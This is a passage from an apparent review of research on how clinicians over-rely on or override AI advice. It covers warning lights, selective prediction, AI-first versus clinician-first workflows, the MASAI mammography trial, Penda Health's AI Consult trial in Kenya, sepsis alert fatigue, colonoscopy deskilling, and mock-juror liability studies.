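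This is an average over all six vignettes. If the nudge had no effect on the three with correct recommendations, it must have raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it also lowered scores on the correct ones by making physicians doubt them, the gain on the flawed ones was larger. The published summary does not distinguish between these possibilities or show whether the reminder or the colours accounted for most of the effect.

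The colours came from other language models. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but short of 100%, and green only if all three were completely confident. A hospital could copy this fairly easily, since it requires no human expert and no knowledge of the right answer.

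It might work less well on a model's own mistakes, though. The researchers altered the recommendations by hand, so the rating models were judging errors that none of them had made. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may rate its answer as reliable for the same reasons that it gave it. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters in the trial, would also be rating its own answers. If the raters share the mistake, a green light could leave the doctor more confident in wrong advice than no light would. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, found that confidence signals can help clinicians rely on AI appropriately, but it also links highly reassuring explanations to over-reliance.

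Warnings will also be wrong more often in a clinic, where most recommendations are correct. In a hypothetical example, the light turns red for 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, 86% of red lights are justified. If only 10% are wrong, as might be the case in practice, the figure falls to 40%. A trial with six vignettes is too short to show whether doctors would learn to ignore such warnings.

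A system could instead display its own uncertainty. The University of California, San Francisco, has registered a trial in which some clinicians assessing chest pain or breathlessness will see a 95% confidence interval around the AI's prediction. This helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the AI in Rainey and colleagues' experiment once gave a wrong verdict with almost complete confidence.

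### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective prediction, the AI withholds any answer that is likely to be wrong, rather than showing it with a warning, and displays a message telling the clinician to decide without it. Developers usually test this by simulation, using decisions that doctors made without AI for the withheld cases. This assumes that doctors who know the AI has withheld an answer will decide as they would if they had no AI.

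In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. A patient could have any combination of the three, and each has its own standard treatment. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw a message in place of doubtful predictions, saying that the model deferred to the clinician.

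| Decisions on conditions with doubtful predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

*Figures from Jabbour and colleagues.*

Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment (commission errors) but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the misleading predictions and 11 percentage points more than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

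When the AI deferred, clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. They had all confirmed beforehand that it was not such a sign, but people can forget a rule they know while looking at a patient's chart. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention. If a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI shows a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia, a clinician might prescribe diuretics and never reconsider antibiotics. Tiredness could also explain part of the increase, because everyone treated the cases without AI first.

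With AI, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher than without it among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, and 13 points higher among the 181 who had not. Training might therefore help. But the experienced users were also more likely to be older, to be male, and to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and any of these differences could explain the result.

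The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage that no hospital could reproduce. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones so that the system was not perfect. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates and would still show some confident errors. One possible improvement is to withhold all three predictions whenever one is doubtful, so that a partial list cannot mislead anyone. Jabbour and colleagues mention a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. For a patient with several possible conditions, however, withholding all three predictions would also remove correct advice.

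### AI first, AI second or in parallel

Cognitive forcing has so far meant that the doctor answers before the AI does. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with its reverse in the Stanford and Microsoft trial of 70 physicians. In one group, 27 physicians read an analysis by a customised GPT-4 before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers. Both groups could also see a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

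Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a decision about a patient. The AI-first group was also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the AI-second group's average to 723 seconds.

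These results do not mean that seeing the AI first is safer. GPT-4 scored 87% alone, while the physicians' unaided first answers scored 75%, so physicians usually gained by moving towards its advice. The researchers planted no errors, and in such a trial the order that makes physicians follow the AI most closely will look best. The AI-second group gives some idea of the risk, because its physicians answered both before and after seeing the advice. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

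Neither group tested a parallel arrangement, in which physician and AI each finish an analysis before seeing the other's. The AI-second group came closest, but the AI received the physician's answers and often repeated them, despite instructions to disregard them. Software could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers. Agreement would then be better evidence that both are right, although they could still make the same mistake.

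Another option is to show the AI's advice only when the user asks for it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this outside medicine, on people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants who chose not to ask did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who asked were more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically. They probably asked because they were unsure, and unsure people are less able to reject a wrong answer.

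### Telling doctors who is responsible

Hospitals can also change what doctors believe about their responsibility instead of changing the display. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. The physicians diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers. At the start, one group was told that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another that physicians and AI developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group received reminders of responsibility when a physician's diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group received no such intervention.

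| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

*Figures from Liu and Wu.*

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The confidence interval ran from 9 points worse to 10 points better, so the instruction could have had a modest effect in either direction, but the result does not support relying on such a policy to keep hospital doctors vigilant. Sharing responsibility equally gave physicians far more misplaced confidence and may have made them less accurate.

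The reminder at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), but it may not have done so by reducing over-reliance. Physicians in this group changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have improved by accepting more good advice. Those who shared responsibility equally also changed their diagnoses more often, yet were 22 points less accurate than the group with reminders. Liu and Wu did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, which would help show whether each group's changes followed good or bad advice. They suggest that shared responsibility made physicians less careful, but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

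The physicians also knew that no patient could be harmed and no one could sue them. A hospital cannot transfer legal responsibility to a developer by displaying a sentence on a screen. Liu and Wu acknowledge that repeated reminders might lose their effect. When physician and AI agreed, the software moved on to the next case, so this kind of reminder cannot catch a disease that both have missed.

### How the countermeasures compare

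Researchers have much better evidence that wrong advice does harm than about how to prevent that harm. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Many of the other factors it examined had inconsistent effects, and only five studies measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

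Selective prediction has the clearest results, because the researchers counted unnecessary and missed treatment separately, and those results are a reason for caution. The warning colours and the reminder at disagreement produced larger overall gains, but each was tested in only one experiment, which did not show how people responded to correct advice. Judging first has been tested the most, but its results are the least consistent. It may still be worth the extra minute because it records what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her and may help her keep her diagnostic skills.

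| Countermeasure | Commission errors | Omission errors | Time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Small or no reduction | Little evidence of benefit; heatmaps may add some | Extra reading | Several experiments, mixed results |
| Clinician judges first | Inconsistent; no overall benefit in the Marburg experiment | Not reported separately | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per written case than AI first | Several experiments, conflicting results |
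| Accuracy reminder and warning colours | Probably fewer; overall score up 7.6 points | Not reported separately | Not reported | One preprint, 72 physicians, planted errors |
| Selective prediction | Back to the level without AI | No improvement; 11 points above the level without AI | Not reported | One experiment, 259 clinicians, near-perfect choice of what to withhold |
| Clinician and AI in parallel | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None from these trials |
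| Reminder of responsibility at disagreement | Unknown; overall accuracy up 12.5 points | No help when both miss the disease | Not reported | One experiment, 96 physicians |

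## Trials and monitoring in working clinics

Most countermeasures tested so far change what one clinician sees on a screen. A hospital can also change how many people check each case, then follow its patients to find any missed diagnoses. Researchers in southwest Sweden did this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which they believe was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening.

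### One reader or two

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI risk score determined the number of readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

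For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. The marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to switch them on only after their own reading. This is an incomplete form of cognitive forcing, because the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and a low score may have made some of them search less carefully. If a mammogram was in the riskiest 1%, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so they needed a definite reason to override the software. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which received standard double reading instead.

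*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported what happened to the women over the next two years. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
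|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Figures from Hernström and colleagues, Gommers and colleagues and Lund University. The third row is recalls minus cancers found.*

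AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. It produced almost no extra false alarms.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did. It is therefore good evidence that removing nearly half of the readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not establish the reduction announced in the university's headline.

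Sensitivity did rise significantly, but that figure can mislead. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including those that would never have harmed the woman. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of that difference of 65 may be luck. The rest presumably reflects cancers that remained undiagnosed in the control group and would be found at a later screening, through symptoms, or not at all.

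Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, and it can lead to an operation the woman did not need. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit. However, both early detection and overdiagnosis would produce small cancers that have not spread. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because the number of cancers in the control group should catch up if the extra cancers were simply found early. As Sánchez points out, the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

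MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the software's performance. It also cannot separate the effects of the risk score, the delayed marks and the recall rule, because the researchers tested them together.

Other studies have tested different ways of using AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone came close (0.98). According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists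 reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review pooled the three results but advised readers not to use the pooled figure, because the studies had asked different questions.

The Swedish result is consistent with Taib and colleagues' experiment, which measured only the harm on cancers that the software had left unmarked. Some women in MASAI may have fared worse despite the overall gain. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of two versions of a mammography model, found that the older version gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two.

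### Better diagnoses without better outcomes

Researchers can count the cancers that a breast screening reading missed, but it is much harder to tell whether better diagnosis has helped patients in primary care, because most of them recover whatever the diagnosis.

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to review a clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow light led clinical officer Vyonne Njeri to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect.

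In a randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool, and analysed 9,347 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

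The number of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, but it is a difference in adjusted odds and could be due to chance.

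Diagnoses and treatment plans seemed to improve when clinical officers had AI. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans in visits where the officer had the tool. Part of this gain may reflect better writing, because clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. A complete treatment plan in the record also does not guarantee that the patient received the treatment.

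An improvement in diagnosis has to survive several further steps before it changes an outcome:

failures prevented = share of diagnoses corrected × share of those that change treatment × share of changed treatments that prevent a failure

Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI corrects the diagnosis in 6% of visits, half of these corrections change the treatment, and one changed treatment in ten prevents a failure. The result is 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.003, or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a much smaller one. A co-author told Michigan Public that about 139,000 people would be needed.

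The records also show that care often stopped after a patient's risk or disease was identified. Clinical officers with AI classed 1,447 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes but tested only 74 of them, a share no higher than in the control group. Of 132 patients in the AI group with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23 started treatment. A correct diagnosis does little for the other 109 until somebody treats them, and even then 14 days is too short to see the benefit. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might not have counted as a treatment failure either, because his condition could have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks.

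An earlier study at Penda produced more favourable headlines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits during a quality-improvement project in which half of the clinicians had an almost identical tool. Physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded this study and took part in the analysis. For the later trial, it provided computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the design or analysis.

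The two studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. During the earlier project, managers coached clinicians and told them how their responses to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The trial added no such incentives, so it is a better guide to what happens when a hospital introduces a tool without them.

### Alerts that clinicians ignore

Software that predicts sepsis runs continuously on many hospital wards, and staff ignore many of its alerts. The best-known example is a model built into the software of Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sánchez cites an independent validation by Wong and colleagues (2021), who applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged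 patients had it. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version.

When only 12% of alerts are right, a nurse who dismisses one is usually making the correct decision. But she may be dismissing it after looking at the patient or because she has stopped reading alerts. The second is alert fatigue, a loss of attention that sets in when too many alerts are false or unimportant. The override rate, the share of alerts that staff reject, cannot tell the two apart:

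override rate = (1 − v)·f + v·m

Here v is the alert's positive predictive value, f is the share of false alerts that staff override, and m is the share of true alerts that they override. Two wards could each receive 100 alerts, of which 12 are true, and both have an override rate of 88%. Staff on the first ward examine every patient, dismiss all 88 false alerts and act on all 12 true ones. Staff on the second ward dismiss 88 alerts without examining the patients and act on 12 chosen at random, which will include only one or two of the patients with sepsis.

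A system can be useful even when clinicians override many of its alerts. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asked clinicians to record whether they agreed with each sepsis alert. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed only 38% of those. In a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, Adams and colleagues found that the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

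TREWS thus got clinicians' attention, which many alert systems fail to do. It is less certain that it saved lives, because researchers did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed an alert sooner when the sepsis was easier to recognise or the ward was better staffed, either of which could have improved survival without the software. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

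The Kenyan trial provides newer data on alert response, though not for sepsis. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinical officer's response justified in only 284 cases. This looks like widespread under-reliance, which a manager might miss by looking only at the outright override rate of 23%. However, the panel was working from records, while the clinical officer had met the patient and may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a test the patient could not afford.

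Penda's earlier project shows how much clinicians' response to alerts depends on the tool's design. Staff found that early versions raised red alerts over minor gaps in the patient's history, and that acknowledging one alert could trigger another. Alerts that appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory came too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda changed the thresholds and made the tool check each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on from it.

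Even then, showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the tool silently (in "shadow mode") for clinicians without access. At the start, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

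A falling rate is encouraging only if the alerts are right and clinicians respond by changing the patient's care. Clinicians who know that managers are ranking them may also learn to write notes that turn the light green. In Korom and colleagues' sample, physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits even when the final light for diagnosis was green, and in 46% when it was red. More than half of the unresolved red alerts may therefore have been reasonable to ignore. These percentages are rough because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

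### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A clinician who works with AI every day may also become less able to notice what it misses. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where quality is measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI raises this rate while it is in use. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly because more small adenomas were found, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer.

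Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be small or serious.

Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less actively when no mark can appear, which would explain the fall. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the patients' ages or the doctors' workload, could also have lowered the rate. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, and the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. If so, they might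 recover after a few sessions without AI, but the study did not test this.

Sánchez last searched the literature in August 2026 and relies on this one study for evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy. He regards such before-and-after evidence as hypothesis-generating. Because he chose studies selectively, he may have left out a replication. A convincing replication would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it.

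In the Kenyan project, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not see the alerts. Clinicians may have learned from the alerts to avoid mistakes, though they may also have learned to write notes that the tool would rate more favourably. The difference from the colonoscopy findings may be partly because AI Consult gave reasons that clinicians could apply to the next patient, while a colonoscopy mark shows only where to look in one patient. No study has compared the two kinds of advice directly.

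Some doctors doubt that lost skills matter much. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over time, he says, better technology let them treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example applies less well to oversight, because a doctor who is supposed to find what the software misses needs to be able to find it unaided.

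### What a hospital should log

A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians catch the AI's errors has to record the AI's advice and the clinician's judgment in each case, then find out later whether each was correct. Most of this information already passes through the hospital's computers, but the final diagnosis in a patient's record does not show what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice.

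| What to log | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, software version, alert threshold and time of display | Whether an update changed the advice, and whether it came in time |
| The clinician's judgement before and after seeing the advice | How often advice corrected a mistake or caused one |
| Cases the software could not process | Whether the backup arrangement worked |
| Overrides, with reasons, and an expert review of a random sample | Whether staff reject bad advice or simply ignore alerts |
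| Later outcomes, including those of patients the AI cleared | How many cases the AI and the clinician both missed |
| Results from regular sessions without AI | Whether unaided skill is declining |

The software version matters because an update can change who gets a second reader. In the study of two versions of a mammography model, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, but the figure for interval cancers barely changed. A hospital that applied MASAI's rule with a newer version would be using a somewhat different procedure from the one tested in the trial.

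Reviewers should judge a sample of accepted advice as well as overrides, because commission errors occur in cases where the clinician agreed with the AI. Ideally, they should form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, which might otherwise sway them too. To find omission errors, the hospital has to follow up patients whom neither the AI nor the clinician flagged, through cancer registries, return visits or a second reading of a random sample of scans reported as normal.

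Outcomes can also mislead once staff begin to act on the AI's output. If an alert leads a nurse to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look false in the records. Shadow mode avoids this because staff cannot see the alerts. Comparing silent alerts with visible ones also shows whether the display changes what clinicians do. But a hospital with good reason to think an alert saves lives could not ethically hide it from staff for long.

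Patients' true outcomes can take years to establish. The MASAI researchers published their interval cancer results about three years after screening the last woman. A hospital therefore also needs measures it can check every week, such as the share of patients the AI flags and how often clinicians' first judgements disagree with it. If disagreement rises suddenly, the hospital should investigate whether the software or the staff have changed. Penda also reviewed every safety report that might involve AI Consult to see whether an alert had caused the harm, failed to prevent it or been ignored.

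How often clinicians correct the AI when it is wrong (r in the formula for team accuracy) is the most important number and the hardest to estimate, because a hospital needs enough cases in which the AI was wrong. The Kenyan panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts among the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed. If clinicians had rejected half of those 42, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A single clinic might need years to collect that many errors, and by then the software would probably have changed, so hospitals that use the same version would do better to pool their records.

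## Surveys, interviews and mock-jury studies on why clinicians follow or override AI

A hospital's log can show how often clinicians override an AI, but the reasons they pick from a menu during a busy shift explain little. Some researchers have therefore interviewed clinicians about what makes them use or ignore software. Others have studied fear of blame, one possible influence, by asking people to judge imaginary malpractice cases.

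### Physicians on software that reads heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals have long used programs that suggest an interpretation of each ECG, and newer AI can also look for signs of disease that human readers cannot see. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews from early 2024 with 12 physicians in Stockholm about this newer AI. All 12 read ECGs daily or almost daily and worked with the same older program. None had used the newer AI, so they were predicting how they would respond to it, largely from experience with the older program.

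Physicians had lost much of their trust in the older program because of its false alarms. One described being irritated when it reported minor changes that the physician had already dismissed, and another had stopped using its interpretations. Yet several trusted it when it labelled an ECG normal, which could lead to omission errors.

The physicians wanted evidence that the AI worked on different groups of patients, and continued checks after its introduction. One wanted to know when a doctor could rely on the AI instead of reading the ECG or asking a colleague. Another would not accept the AI's output alone for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, but thought the output alone might be enough for other questions, as it is with a blood test for inflammation. Allgårdh and colleagues conclude from the interviews that overall accuracy is not enough and that tests should cover emergency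 departments, different ECG machines and misplaced electrodes.

Time also mattered, because AI that sorted out the normal ECGs could free physicians to talk to patients, but someone would have to assess every additional finding. An ECG taken for chest pain might produce a risk estimate for an unrelated disease, which a doctor would then have to explain and follow up. One physician thought an AI result should arrive in the inbox like a laboratory result and count only once a physician had signed it. That physician would then be responsible if it was wrong. Physicians with full inboxes could end up signing many results without properly checking them.

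Twelve interviews can reveal reasons that a hospital had not thought of, but they can't show how common those reasons are. The first four physicians referred the other eight, so the group may have thought alike. The researchers also chose the topics, partly from earlier studies, so a physician who answered a question about over-reliance might never have raised it unprompted.

### Surgeons and the OR Black Box

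Surgeons who had used a real system had more practical complaints. The OR Black Box records video, sound and patient data in the operating room. Maikhuri (2026) explains in *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* that it stores the surgical videos, flags unusual operations for review and rates how well teams follow the safety checklist. Because it does not diagnose patients, the study concerns whether clinicians find a system worth using at all, which comes before whether they accept its advice.

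Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the introduction of operating-room AI at three large academic centres, and published the results in *JAMA Surgery* in January 2026. According to HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR*, 17 of the surgeons (57%) were neutral about the technology, 11 (37%) were positive and 2 (7%) were negative. Interviewees said that the AI needed a lot of extra training to be usable, that getting data on an operation was slow and difficult, and that the system was poor at predicting complications. It had also led to little academic output.

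The hospitals had introduced the system in very different ways. Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, told HCPLive that misunderstandings often persisted even where leaders had worked hard to explain the system, because surgeons assumed that an AI could do everything. A surgeon with that expectation may trust a system too much at first and give up on it after a few disappointments. The study mainly measured the gap between what people expected and what they got, so the neutral majority could include both regular users and surgeons who rarely used the system.

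### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy and further care that could be harmful. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document why she is not ordering a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the delay has harmed the patient and the endocrinologist may be liable.

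Overriding the AI therefore takes up the clinician's time that day, even if she is right. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to catch the AI's errors moves responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. Their example is hypothetical, but researchers have tested part of it by asking people to act as jurors.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

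Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports a sample of 1,334 American adults. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two cases in which a patient sued a radiologist, one for missing a brain bleed in a stroke patient and the other for missing a chest abnormality, an error that led to delayed treatment and death. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions. One left out AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

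Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had found it. Bernstein warned that a radiologist who misses something the AI caught could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced the blame, probably because a juror sees only an override that ended badly. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 of the AI's flags and is right about 98 of them. Only the other two can lead to a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, and in both she appears to have ignored a correct warning. A juror who knows that most of the AI's flags are false can see why she might have dismissed a correct one.

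Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters, in a study published in *Nature Health* in 2026 and detailed in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other.

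Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) when he had read it twice. The difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 33 percentage points, calculated from these counts. The scan, the mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Participants apparently credited the radiologist for forming his own opinion, even though it was wrong.

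This gives hospitals a legal reason to use cognitive forcing, despite its mixed effects on accuracy. A hospital might adopt it to protect staff without checking whether it helps patients. It is unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### When the AI recommends a treatment

Legal scholars had expected physicians to reject unusual treatment recommendations from an AI to avoid liability, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepted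 the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

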